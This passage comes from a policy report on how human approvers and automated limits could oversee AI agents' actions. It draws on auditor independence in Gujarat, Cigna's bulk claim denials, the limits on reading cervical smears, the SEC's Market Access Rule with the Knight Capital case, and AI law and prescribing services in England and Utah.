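The trial's remedies might suit these auditors better than they would suit someone approving pension transfers. A second evaluator can repeat the same tests on a saved, fixed version of a company's model, whereas a factory's emissions vary from day to day. The six companies could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could set the fees and draw each company's evaluator from a list of qualified ones.

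Even then, the reports would go to a committee of the company's own board. In Gujarat, auditors reported to a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity, and only the factories with the most to fear from the regulator cleaned up. An accurate report on an AI model might still persuade directors to delay a release, especially if they worry about lawsuits, but the accord does not require a company to get the auditor's consent before releasing anything.

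### The case for letting the company choose

There are reasonable arguments for letting a company choose its own checker. The company knows its product and can look for someone who understands it. It can compare prices and hire without waiting for a public body to assign someone at random. Auditors also need time to learn a complicated business, and frequent reassignment would waste what they had learned.

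A company may want a strict auditor because customers and insurers will trust the result. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. This argument is stronger for the six AI companies than it was for textile factories, since large customers may read the reports before they buy.

But a company that needs to pass an audit can use its knowledge of the market to find the auditor most likely to pass it. In Gujarat, shopping around for a lower price pushed fees below the cost of doing the work. Reputation also offers less protection when there are very few clients, because an auditor that loses one of the six companies loses a sixth of this market. Gujarat's auditors gave in to their clients even though they had hundreds of factories to sell to.

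Random assignment can keep most of the benefits of letting firms choose their auditors. The draw can be limited to auditors who are competent in the particular product, much as the FCA now gives approvers permission for particular kinds of promotion. The researchers suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor has a lot to learn. Longer assignments would also avoid most of the delay, because an AI agent's operator would get its approver once, at the start, rather than for every transfer.

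## How many decisions one person can review: bulk insurance denials and the US limit on smear slides

An approver with no financial reason to say yes may still have too little time to check. A volume limit caps how many items one person may approve in a given time, so that each can get some attention. Gujarat limited each audit team to 15 factories a year. US health insurers generally set no such limit for the doctors who reject claims, and one doctor at Cigna rejected 121,000 claims in two months. US laboratories that read cervical smears have had a strict limit since the early 1990s, and researchers have measured the effects of working faster.

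### Cigna's batches of denials

In many US states, a doctor must review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. This doctor, known as a medical director, usually works for the insurer. In March 2023, ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum used Cigna's internal records to show how quickly its medical directors reviewed claims.

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), uses a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which Cigna will cover each one. Software checks each bill against the list, and Cigna pays if the procedure and diagnosis match. Otherwise the claim goes to a medical director, who signs the denials in batches. Former employees said the doctors never opened the patient's file, and one said it took 10 seconds to submit 50 denials.

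Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The busiest doctor rejected 121,000 of them. Even if that doctor had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, there would have been only 9.5 seconds for each claim. At the average of 1.2 seconds, the 121,000 claims would have taken about 40 hours, or one working week. Cigna could have worked this out itself, because it sent its medical directors a monthly spreadsheet of how many PxDx cases each had cleared.

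One of the rejected claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, had bone pain, and the test confirmed a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although it would have been difficult to document one without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test, and the company paid.

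Few patients appeal. Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal against a PxDx denial, which would have left about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials in place with no further review. Across the insurers in federal data, customers appealed about 0.2% of 49 million denials in 2021, Ali Rogin reported for PBS News Hour.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine claims, and that the reviews happen after treatment, so nobody goes without care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over the system, Cigna said that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate but gave no alternative. It also said that its doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information.

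A doctor should be involved in a denial because the patient's history may justify a test that the policy doesn't cover for the listed diagnosis, and nobody can judge that in 1.2 seconds. Cigna has a point about easy cases. If a policy covers a test for four diagnoses and the bill lists a fifth, a doctor can confirm the mismatch in seconds, but the software has already found it.

The speed also made the denials profitable. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PxDx, told ProPublica that cheap claims had cost more to review than to pay. A conventional denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Before adding a nerve test to the list, Cigna estimated in 2014 that the change would reject 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 a claim, so conventional reviews would have cost more than they saved.

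### The lawsuits have not settled whether this counts as review

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in 2023. In March 2025 the court dismissed their main claim, for benefits under their health plans, but let two others continue. One alleges that Cigna breached its duty to act in its members' interests. The other alleges that it broke California's unfair competition law, and relies partly on a state rule about who may decide that care is medically unnecessary.

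By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under the timetable both sides proposed, the patients would ask the court on 29 October to let them represent everyone in their position, and Cigna would have until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

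A verdict could therefore come more than four years after the story broke, and a settlement would leave the legal question open. Both sets of plaintiffs are suing the company, not the doctors who signed.

### State laws require a doctor but set no minimum time

Several states have since passed laws on software in insurance decisions. California's SB 1120 is the best known.

| Law | In force since | Main rule for denials on medical grounds |
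|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Software may not deny care. A licensed doctor or other competent professional must decide, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | Reviewers may not use an automated system to make any part of the decision to deny. |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Software may not deny care or replace a health professional's role in the decision. |
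| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement. |

None of the four sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of cases. California does set deadlines for insurers' decisions, but these only limit how long a review can take.

Arizona's law comes closest to banning what Cigna did, because "individually" seems to rule out signing 50 denials at once. But a doctor could still open 50 claims one after another and spend two seconds on each. California's wording may be more useful to a regulator, since a doctor who never opened a file would struggle to show they had considered the patient's history. SB 1120 also covers any "software tool", which matters because Cigna (2025) denied in its answer to the lawsuit that PxDx is an "algorithm".

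Many states already required a doctor's review when Cigna introduced its PxDx software, and Cigna had doctors sign the denials. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica in 2023 that medical directors who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it hard to comply with the law as it then stood. A rule that a human must decide adds little unless someone checks how the human decides. State insurance laws also generally do not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans insured through work.

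### The "Pap mills" and the 100-slide limit

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells from the cervix. A cytotechnologist, a specialist trained to recognise abnormal cells, examines the sample on a glass slide under a microscope and sends anything suspicious to a pathologist. If the technologist sees nothing wrong, that is usually the final result, so a woman may not find out for years that the technologist missed an early cancer.

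In November 1987 The Wall Street Journal exposed high-volume laboratories it called "Pap mills". *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) recounts that before the reforms that followed, some laboratories paid technologists by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. Women had died of cervical cancer after high-volume laboratories wrongly cleared their smears, according to Reason's *A Woman's Worry* (1993). Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988.

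Under the resulting rules, a technologist may examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and must take at least eight hours to do so. *Informatics applied to cytology* gives the hourly equivalent as 12.5 slides, so someone who screens for four hours may read no more than 50. The hourly limit prevents technologists from rushing through 100 slides in a few hours. It applies even to someone who reads one slide a year, who must spend at least 4.8 minutes on it.

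The pathologist in charge must also set a personal limit for each technologist and reassess it every six months. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspected laboratories, told Paxton that 95% to 99% of technologists had the maximum limit of 100. Most of them may deserve it, but a supervisor can also give everyone the maximum without looking at their results.

States can set stricter limits. New York allows 80 cervical slides a day, or up to 96 if the laboratory's director approves it for an experienced and accurate technologist. In August 2026 the state proposed raising the limit to 100 for everyone and deleting that exception (New York State Department of Health, *Specialty Requirements by Category*, 2026). The limit would still apply to the total number of slides a person reads across all the laboratories where they work. A limit for people who approve AI agents' actions would also need to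 apply across operators, or someone working for three of them could approve three times the limit.

### Re-reading slides and testing the readers

Laboratories must re-read at least 10% of the slides that each technologist has passed as negative, including some from high-risk patients, before reporting those results. This catches very few of the errors. *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) cites an earlier estimate that re-reading finds about 30% of missed abnormalities, so re-reading a random tenth of the negatives would find only about 3% of them. The sample can help a supervisor spot a careless technologist over time, but it does not protect most patients.

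Technologists and pathologists must also pass a regular proficiency test on slides with known answers. The Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smear Doctors Defend Know-How* reported that 9% of technologists failed, as did 13% of the doctors who relied on technologists to screen their slides first.

Professional bodies complained that the test was partly a matter of luck. *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations* describes three slides with the same official answer. Test-takers gave that answer 92% and 94% of the time for two of the slides, but only 67% of the time for the third. Ann Moriarty, who chaired the College of American Pathologists' cytology committee, told Paxton that people had mostly become better at taking the test. Test-takers also know they are being tested, so slipping known abnormal slides into an ordinary day's work would show more about how carefully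 someone reads the hundredth slide.

### Slides that a machine has read first

Most laboratories now use less labour than the 1988 rules assumed, because a machine can scan the slide first. The most common system in the research, ThinPrep, picks out 22 small areas for the technologist to examine. If all 22 look normal, the technologist can report the slide as negative without looking at the rest, but if anything looks abnormal, they must examine the whole slide.

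The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves these machines, at first allowed up to 200 slides a day with ThinPrep. In 2010 it clarified how to count them. A slide counts as half if the technologist looks only at the selected areas, as one if they read it entirely by hand, and as one and a half if they do both. The daily maximum under this count is 100, so a technologist can still pass 200 slides if none needs a full examination.

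That allows 144 seconds for each slide. *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force* (Elsheikh, 2012) estimated that handling the slide and using the computer take 91 of them. That leaves the technologist 53 seconds for 22 areas, or 2.4 seconds for each.

The evidence for such a high limit was weak. In the manufacturer's trial, the fastest technologist worked a little over four hours a day, and the researchers scaled up the hourly rate to eight hours to get an average of 230 slides a day. No one in the trial kept up that pace for a full day, and the calculation ignored breaks and tiredness. A regulator deciding how many AI agent actions a person can approve with the help of an AI summary could easily make the same mistake, so it should ask for results from people doing the job all day.

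### What happened when technologists worked faster

Elsheikh and colleagues tested this at a laboratory in Indianapolis, where three technologists used ThinPrep to read 9,667 smears over eight weeks. They began at their usual pace, then worked as fast as they felt was safe, and finally tried to go about 15% faster still. Their colleagues re-read every slide.

| | Usual pace | Fastest phase |
|---|---|---|
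| Slides a day, each counted as one | 88 | 118 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides examined in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Known misses for every 100 slides reported as abnormal | 3.8 | 7.0 |

The fall in abnormal results is very unlikely to be due to chance. The rise in known misses might be, because there were only 11 misses in one phase and 21 in the other. But among the slides the technologists called borderline, the share with high-risk HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, rose from 48% to 59%. This also suggests that they were overlooking real abnormalities, and had probably stopped reporting the subtler cases.

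Under the FDA's 2010 counting method, 118 slides, with a fifth examined in full, count as about 83. The technologists screened for 6.7 hours a day, and the hourly rule allows almost 84 slides in that time. Accuracy therefore fell at a pace the law would permit.

The researchers told the technologists there was no quota, but the technologists set themselves one, and two used a timer. They said afterwards that they had ignored subtle warning signs and thought less about the patients. Sometimes they could not remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. None of them thought they could work like that routinely.

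Three people is a very small sample, and the fastest phase always came last, when they may have been tired of the experiment. A second study, with three technologists at another laboratory and a different machine, used the same sequence and got a similar result. As the technologists went from reviewing 77 slides a day to 114, the share they reported as abnormal fell from 15.5% to 10.5%.

The American Society of Cytopathology, a professional body, responded by recommending that laboratories using these machines average no more than 70 slides a day per technologist, as the FDA counts them. It also recommended a full examination of at least 15% of slides, as Elsheikh (2015) explains. The second recommendation matters because, under the FDA's counting rule, a full examination uses three times as much of the day's allowance as a quick pass, which gives a technologist under pressure to get through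 more slides a reason not to look further. A limit on how many AI agent actions one person may review could have the same effect if sending an action for closer review used more of that person's allowance.

### Working out how many people a review needs

The number of items one person can review follows from a simple formula:

**items per day = review seconds available ÷ seconds per item**

An eight-hour day has 28,800 seconds. If the reviewer takes no breaks, the formula gives these maximums:

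| Item | Seconds each | Items per day |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna denial, at the reported average | 1.2 | 24,000 |
| Smear, selected areas only | 144 | 200 |
| AI agent's action, at three minutes | 180 | 160 |
| Smear, read in full by hand | 288 | 100 |
| Pension transfer, at 20 minutes | 1,200 | 24 |

Cigna's busiest doctor averaged about 3,000 denials a day. At three minutes per denial, that daily load would have required 19 doctors, and the full 300,000 denials would have kept 47 doctors busy for the two months.

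Suppose an AI agent proposes 50,000 actions a day and a person reviews each one for three minutes. That is 2,500 hours of work a day, or 313 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. Elsheikh found that technologists spend about six and a half hours of an eight-hour shift screening, and at that rate the company would need 385. One reviewer working without a break could cover 0.3% of the actions. If only one action in a hundred needed review, four people could do it. The formula does not cover how many errors they would miss, which the worked example of an approval scheme below estimates.

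A regulator can also use the formula to look for rubber-stamping without watching anyone work or opening any files. If a company reported that ten people had approved 50,000 actions in an eight-hour day, they could have spent an average of no more than 5.8 seconds on each, and the regulator would know that something was wrong.

### Cost and access

Muney told ProPublica that reviewing each denial manually would mean hiring many more doctors and would make medicine more expensive. But a short review need not cost much. If a doctor costs $200 an hour, three minutes costs $10 and 20 minutes costs $67, both well below the $135 that Cigna expected to save on each nerve test. These figures leave out the nurses and administrators who helped push the cost of a conventional denial to a few hundred dollars. Even so, doctors could have spent much longer than 1.2 seconds on each denial without doing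 a full conventional review.

The cost objection is stronger for smears, because a higher price could lead some women to skip the test. *Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (1992) describes opponents' concern that the new rules would reduce screening among high-risk, vulnerable women. In the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears*, an obstetricians' representative said that most women who died of cervical cancer had not had a yearly smear. A rule that prevents some misreadings can still increase deaths overall if it stops enough women from being screened.

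If an AI agent proposes 50,000 actions a day, reviewing each one at $10 would cost $500,000 a day. Almost no business could justify that for routine payments, so class approval would suit them better. But $10 or even $67 is little to pay for checking a £300,000 pension transfer.

### Delay

Once reviewers reach a volume limit, the remaining items wait or go through unreviewed. Who loses out depends on what happens to unreviewed items by default. Before PxDx, Cigna simply paid many cheap claims, so a cap on denials would probably have pushed it to pay more of them. With smears, women wait longer for results. If a pension transfer went unreviewed, the money would stay where it was, which would protect a customer who is about to make a mistake but could hurt one who needs the money quickly.

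A legislator who limits how many decisions one person can review should therefore also set what happens when a decision isn't reviewed in time. Waiting is usually safer for actions that nobody can undo, with a faster route for urgent cases. When an insurer wants to refuse payment, it may be fairer to pay the claim if no doctor has reviewed it by the deadline. The insurer would then have a reason to hire enough doctors.

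### Shallow review within the limit

A volume limit gives reviewers time to check each decision but doesn't ensure that they use it. Equity for Growth approved fewer than two promotions a month and still let misleading ones through. At Cigna's average speed, a doctor limited to 100 denials a day could sign them all in two minutes. An hourly limit makes that harder, although a reviewer can still leave a file open while doing something else. In *Automated Cytology Workload*, Gill (2012) thought that almost any limit below the existing ones would be an improvement, but that changing the numbers was not enough.

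Employers can also turn a limit into a target. Moriarty mentioned rumours that laboratory owners had told technologists to finish 200 machine-assisted slides before going home. In its 2010 alert, the FDA warned laboratories not to treat the maximum as an expected level of productivity.

The two studies of faster work do not support the idea that people read more accurately above 100 slides a day, though some laboratory directors argue that technologists work better at higher speeds because they get into a rhythm. Practice does matter, and a doctor quoted in the Los Angeles Times advised women to avoid laboratories that read only the occasional smear. But a busy laboratory can keep each technologist within the limit by employing more of them.

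Moriarty admitted that the original numbers had no scientific backing, but she thought workload limits had improved the reading of smears much more than proficiency tests had. This is an expert's judgement, not a trial result, and laboratories made other changes over the same period, including to how they prepare slides. Her view is still plausible because the limit, unlike the test, applies every working day.

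The limit also depends on someone doing the arithmetic. Bredt took a calculator to his inspections and sometimes found technologists over the limit, usually because they had worked fewer hours than the laboratory had allowed for. He said no laboratory had noticed this before he did. The laboratory then has to re-read every slide from that day. Software that handles approvals for AI agents could count each approval as it happens and stop the reviewer at the limit.

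## Automated trading: limits a broker must set before orders reach the market

No human reviewer could keep up with automated share trading. A single program can send more than 1,000 orders a second, and checking 1,000 orders at three minutes each would take a person 50 hours. Since 2011 the US has instead used a form of class approval, in which a broker must answer for every order and set limits that software applies before the order reaches the market.

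The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, adopted this requirement in November 2010 as the Market Access Rule, or Rule 15c3-5.

### Trading under a broker's name without its checks

Only registered brokers can be members of a US stock exchange. A hedge fund must therefore trade there through a broker, and its orders carry the broker's identification code. The broker is legally responsible for everything that happens under that code, even if the fund's computers made all the decisions. The broker's position is much like that of a section 21 approver whose client has no licence.

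By 2010 some brokers were letting clients send orders straight to the exchange, bypassing the broker's own systems to save a fraction of a second. Traders called this "naked" access when nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) cites an estimate that naked access made up 38% of daily trading in US shares. Some brokers took a client's word that it had suitable controls, and a broker might not have known what its clients were trading in its name.

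The SEC illustrated the danger with a hypothetical malfunctioning program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A similar but smaller incident had already happened in September 2008, when a large number of mistaken orders from one trading firm briefly pushed Google's share price down by as much as 93%.

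The new rule ended naked access by requiring automatic checks before an order enters the market. It covers brokers' trading with their own money as well as their clients' orders.

### What the broker has to limit

The broker must set a credit limit for each client and a capital limit for itself, and its software must reject any order that would exceed them. Orders count towards the limit when the client sends them, because waiting until they are executed would be too late. If a client with a $1 million limit has $900,000 of orders outstanding, the software should reject a new order for $200,000, even if the client hasn't bought anything yet. Many automated orders are never executed, so a broker may count them at less than full value if it has a reasonable model of how many will be.

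If a client with a $1 million limit trades on five exchanges, the broker can set a limit of $200,000 on each. The broker can't raise one of those limits just because the client hasn't used another. Otherwise, orders could pass the separate check on each exchange and still total more than $1 million.

The software must also catch likely mistakes, such as duplicate orders and orders with an implausible price or size. The SEC's example is a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but types 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a credit limit would miss the error, but a comparison with the market price would catch it. Other checks must block orders for securities the client may not trade and keep unauthorised people off the system. The broker's surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades so they can look for market manipulation, which often can't be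 detected from a single order.

Each broker chooses limits that are "reasonably designed" for its business. The rule sets no figures, since a broker serving small savers needs different limits from one serving high-speed funds.

Those limits must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker can buy the software from an outside supplier, but not from the client or the client's affiliates, because the client would then be policing itself. The broker also can't rely on the supplier's assurance that the software works. It may delegate some compliance checks to a client that is itself a registered broker and knows the end customer better, but the delegating broker remains responsible for them. Under a rule like this, Sentient Capital could not have used Huisamen's process to approve London Capital & Finance's promotions.

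FINRA has enforced this part of the rule. According to Finance Magnates' *Day Trading Firm Slapped with Six-Figure Fine for Lax Controls*, it penalised the broker SpeedTrader partly for relying on the clearing firms that process its trades to set and monitor customers' credit limits.

At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Some firms wanted a compliance officer, a risk officer or an outside firm to sign instead. The SEC insisted on the chief executive because it wanted the most senior person to be responsible. One firm objected that few chief executives are compliance specialists, so most would have to hire a consultant for $500,000 to $1 million a year. The SEC estimated the cost of the chief executive's part at $20,275.

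The SEC estimated that running the controls would cost each broker about $82,000 a year in total, or $113 million for all 1,375 brokers. Several firms thought this was far too low, and one expected to spend more than $2 million on building the systems. The SEC also accepted that the checks would slow orders down and could put some small high-speed traders at a disadvantage.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

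Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, about a year after the rule took effect, a software fault cost the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how the loss happened.

The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to different exchanges. In late July, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers, and a technician missed one of them. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and never tested Power Peg again.

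The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When customers' orders with that setting reached the eighth server, they started the old function, which kept sending orders to the market because it could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough.

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with an unintended $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It had also sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them back. Knight lost about $10 million a minute.

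Knight had some warning before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, senior staff could see on their monitoring screen that a large position was building up. The screen did not show the limits, gave no automatic warning and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

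### The limits that Knight was missing

Knight did most of its error checks before orders reached the router, and nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router had already bought 1,000, a simple check could have stopped it from buying more. Knight also limited how far an order's price could be from the market price, but the limit did not apply to these 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened.

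The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. The positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a connected limit would have stopped the router in about a second.

Knight had reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they complied with the rule. Staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if the router failed. London Capital & Finance's verification schedule had a similar gap. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not review its controls again to see whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

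In March 2012, the chief executive signed an annual certification that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, instead of certifying that its controls did comply. The mistake was unintentional, and the chief executive did not notice it. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certifications in a report with a similar mistake.

The SEC treated the wording as a separate breach, but better wording would not have helped Knight. All nine people believed that the firm complied, so they would presumably have signed the correct version too. One signature a year can cover billions of orders, so its value depends entirely on the review behind it. The certification might have done more good if the chief executive had been required to watch a test of the limits, such as someone sending an order that the limits should block.

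Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) said the case was the first under the rule. The payment was less than 3% of what the fault had cost the firm.

Knight's orders affected other investors by moving the prices of dozens of shares, but Knight itself bore a very large loss. Equity for Growth, in contrast, could lose very little if the bonds it approved failed. Knight hadn't connected its limits even though it had hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. This is a good argument for a law that specifies the controls an approver needs and doesn't rely on liability alone.

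### Loose limits and unread alerts

Most recent cases involve brokers that had limits but set them too high. One concerns TD Securities (USA) and Cowen, a broker that merged into it in 2024. The case covers failings between November 2021 and April 2026, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*.

One of the firm's controls limited each order to a percentage of the stock's average daily trading volume. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* reports that the firm had set the limit at 500%. For a stock that trades an average of 2 million shares a day, the control would have allowed an order for 10 million. The firm later cut the limit to 30%, which would stop any order over 600,000 shares.

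Some of the firm's other controls were "soft blocks", which hold an order until a trader at the broker decides whether to release it. Until July 2025 the firm had no proper system for recording and reviewing these decisions. Soft blocks reintroduce human approval for unusual orders, along with the risk that traders will approve them without properly checking.

Cowen had settled with four regulators over the same problems in September 2023 and told them that it had fixed the problems or was doing so, but it had not fixed them. The exchange fined TD Securities $85,000 as part of a $225,000 settlement that included a similar case. A fine of that size may well cost a large broker less than annoying clients by blocking their orders.

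FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA and NYSE American Charges for Market Access Failures* reports that another firm set some thresholds at up to 5,000% of earlier trading volume and applied them only to orders worth more than $1 million. In a third case, described in FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm Over Deficient Documentation on Risk Controls*, the firm had not recorded why it chose its limits, and without those reasons FINRA concluded that some of the limits appeared too high. This is a useful precedent for AI agents because a regulator can ask for the reasons behind a limit before anything has gone wrong.

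Brokers have done worse at the checks that software can't finish by itself. Surveillance software can flag trading that looks manipulative, but a person has to work out what the trader was doing. At Velocity Clearing, a New Jersey broker, the software produced nearly 150,000 alerts between December 2019 and June 2023, and the firm closed more than 147,000 of them, according to Nicholson's *FINRA Fines Velocity Clearing $1 Million for Lapses in Manipulative-Trading Surveillance*. A newer system then generated about 15.2 million alerts. The firm closed nearly all of those without investigating, according to FX News Group's *Velocity Clearing to pay $1M fine for alleged non-compliance with rules*. Reviewing them at one minute each would have taken one person, working full time, more than 120 years. A firm that replaces individual approval with limits and alerts still needs enough people to read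 the alerts, or software that produces fewer of them.

### Whether limits would work for other agents

Automatic limits suit share orders because software can check an order's price and size against a limit without knowing why anyone placed the order. Software could also hold any insurance claim over £5,000, reject duplicates and stop an agent that reached a daily total, but it could not tell that a £400 claim described a burglary that never happened.

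A dose of medicine is also a number, but one limit would not suit every patient because the safe maximum depends on weight, kidney function and other medicines. Letters are the hardest to limit, because a law firm's agent could concede a case in one sentence. The firm could restrict the agent to approved templates, but then a person would already have approved most of the wording.

Even in trading, limits stop orders that are too large or look like mistakes, but not orders that are merely unwise. A fund can still lose its investors' savings through ordinary orders at market prices. Software could hold the £300,000 pension transfer in the opening example because of its size, but could not judge whether it was wise.

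Limits also have to be applied at a point that every action must pass through. Orders can reach an exchange only through a broker, so the broker can check them all. Some private trading venues let firms that aren't brokers trade directly, so the SEC made the venue's operator apply the checks there. Knight's failure shows that the check has to come at the last step. For an AI agent, that means checking the payment instruction that leaves the system, which may differ from the agent's plan.

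A company can send all its agent's letters through one mail server and check them there. An agent that files claims on each insurer's website with the customer's password is harder to control, because the insurer may not be able to tell it from the customer. A hospital's prescribing system can check every prescription, but it would miss an agent telling a patient to stop taking a tablet, which changes the treatment without a new prescription.

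Rejecting a share order does little harm because the trader finds out at once and can correct and resubmit it, usually at a slightly different price. Most letters can also wait, unless a court has set a deadline. But if the software rejects a claim on the last day for filing, the claim may be lost.

Blocking a change of treatment leaves the patient on the old one, which may be more dangerous. If a patient on a blood thinner starts bleeding, for example, they may need a lower dose quickly. Letting agents lower doses but not raise them would not solve this, because too little of the drug can cause a clot. The software would have to pass a blocked change to a clinician who could decide within minutes, so the hospital would still need someone on duty.

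## AI services licensed with human review: Garfield in law and Doctronic in medicine

Software can check the size of a share order, but someone has to judge whether a legal claim is properly drafted or a medicine still suits a patient. Regulators in England and Utah have let two AI services do some of this work. Garfield AI is an English law firm that recovers unpaid debts, and Doctronic is a US health company that renews prescriptions. In both cases, people check everything at first and less later.

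### Garfield's debt claims

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield in 2025. According to New Law Journal's *AI law firm gets regulatory approval* (2025), the firm acts only for claimants and guides them through the small claims court, which generally hears claims of up to £10,000.

Suppose a customer owes a builder £3,000. The builder uploads the details, and Garfield writes a polite reminder for £2. If the customer still doesn't pay, it drafts a formal letter before action for £7.50, then a claim form and particulars of claim for £50. Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm In Bid To Broaden Access* reports that Garfield can also apply for default judgment, manage settlement negotiations and prepare for trial.

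The builder must approve each step. The system may not propose case law, which the SRA considers a high-risk area for language models. Garfield also told clients on its website that it would not advise on the merits of a case, according to The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*.

The builder's approval can't replace a professional check, just as the pension saver's consent can't in the opening example. Someone who has never seen a claim form is unlikely to notice what is missing from one, and may approve a hopeless claim because nobody has said it is hopeless. The customer has no say in whether the claim is sent.

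The SRA said Garfield's named solicitors are responsible for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong. The firm must also carry at least the minimum insurance required of every regulated law firm. The regulator can therefore discipline those solicitors, and a client who loses money can claim against an insured firm.

Philip Young, a co-founder, said at the launch that he was watching all the documents from live claims and planned to move to a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in them, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. His confidence is a weak test because he benefits if the firm grows. After the change, the client might be the only person to read every document before it goes out.

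Garfield's prices make it hard to keep checking everything. If a solicitor's time costs £200 an hour, the £2 fee for a letter covers 36 seconds of it. If the solicitor checks only one letter in 20, the fees from all 20 cover 12 minutes on that letter, but leave nothing for running the service.

English law reserves the conduct of litigation, which includes starting a claim, for authorised people. In September 2025 the High Court held in *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* that a law firm's unauthorised employees could not conduct litigation even under a solicitor's supervision. The Court of Appeal reversed this in March 2026, holding that such employees may do the work on an authorised lawyer's behalf if the lawyer supervises them properly and remains responsible. The case was about human staff, so it doesn't settle how much of a claim a solicitor can delegate to software.

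The SRA has since authorised another AI-enabled firm, LawFairy. The SRA told the International Bar Association's *Future of law* that it had authorised LawFairy as it would any law firm, so there is no separate permission like the one UK finance now requires for approvers. Much less is public about Garfield's accuracy than about Doctronic's, and it is unclear how far Young has moved from checking everything to checking samples.

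### What Utah waived for Doctronic

State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for a company that wants to test an AI service. The office signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI to authorise renewals of existing prescriptions. The state's licensing division will not treat this as unlawful practice while Doctronic keeps to the agreement. Patients keep their right to sue if the AI harms them.

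Under the waiver, the division also will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, provided that the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. As long as doctors still review each renewal, they are more than named prescribers, so the protection may not cover a careless review. Once the AI acts alone, though, a prescription could name a doctor who never saw the request and whose licence is not at risk. It would then appear to have an approver when it had none. The SRA instead kept Garfield's named solicitors responsible for everything the system produces.

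Utah cannot waive federal law. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical care, and that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

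### Which prescriptions the AI can renew

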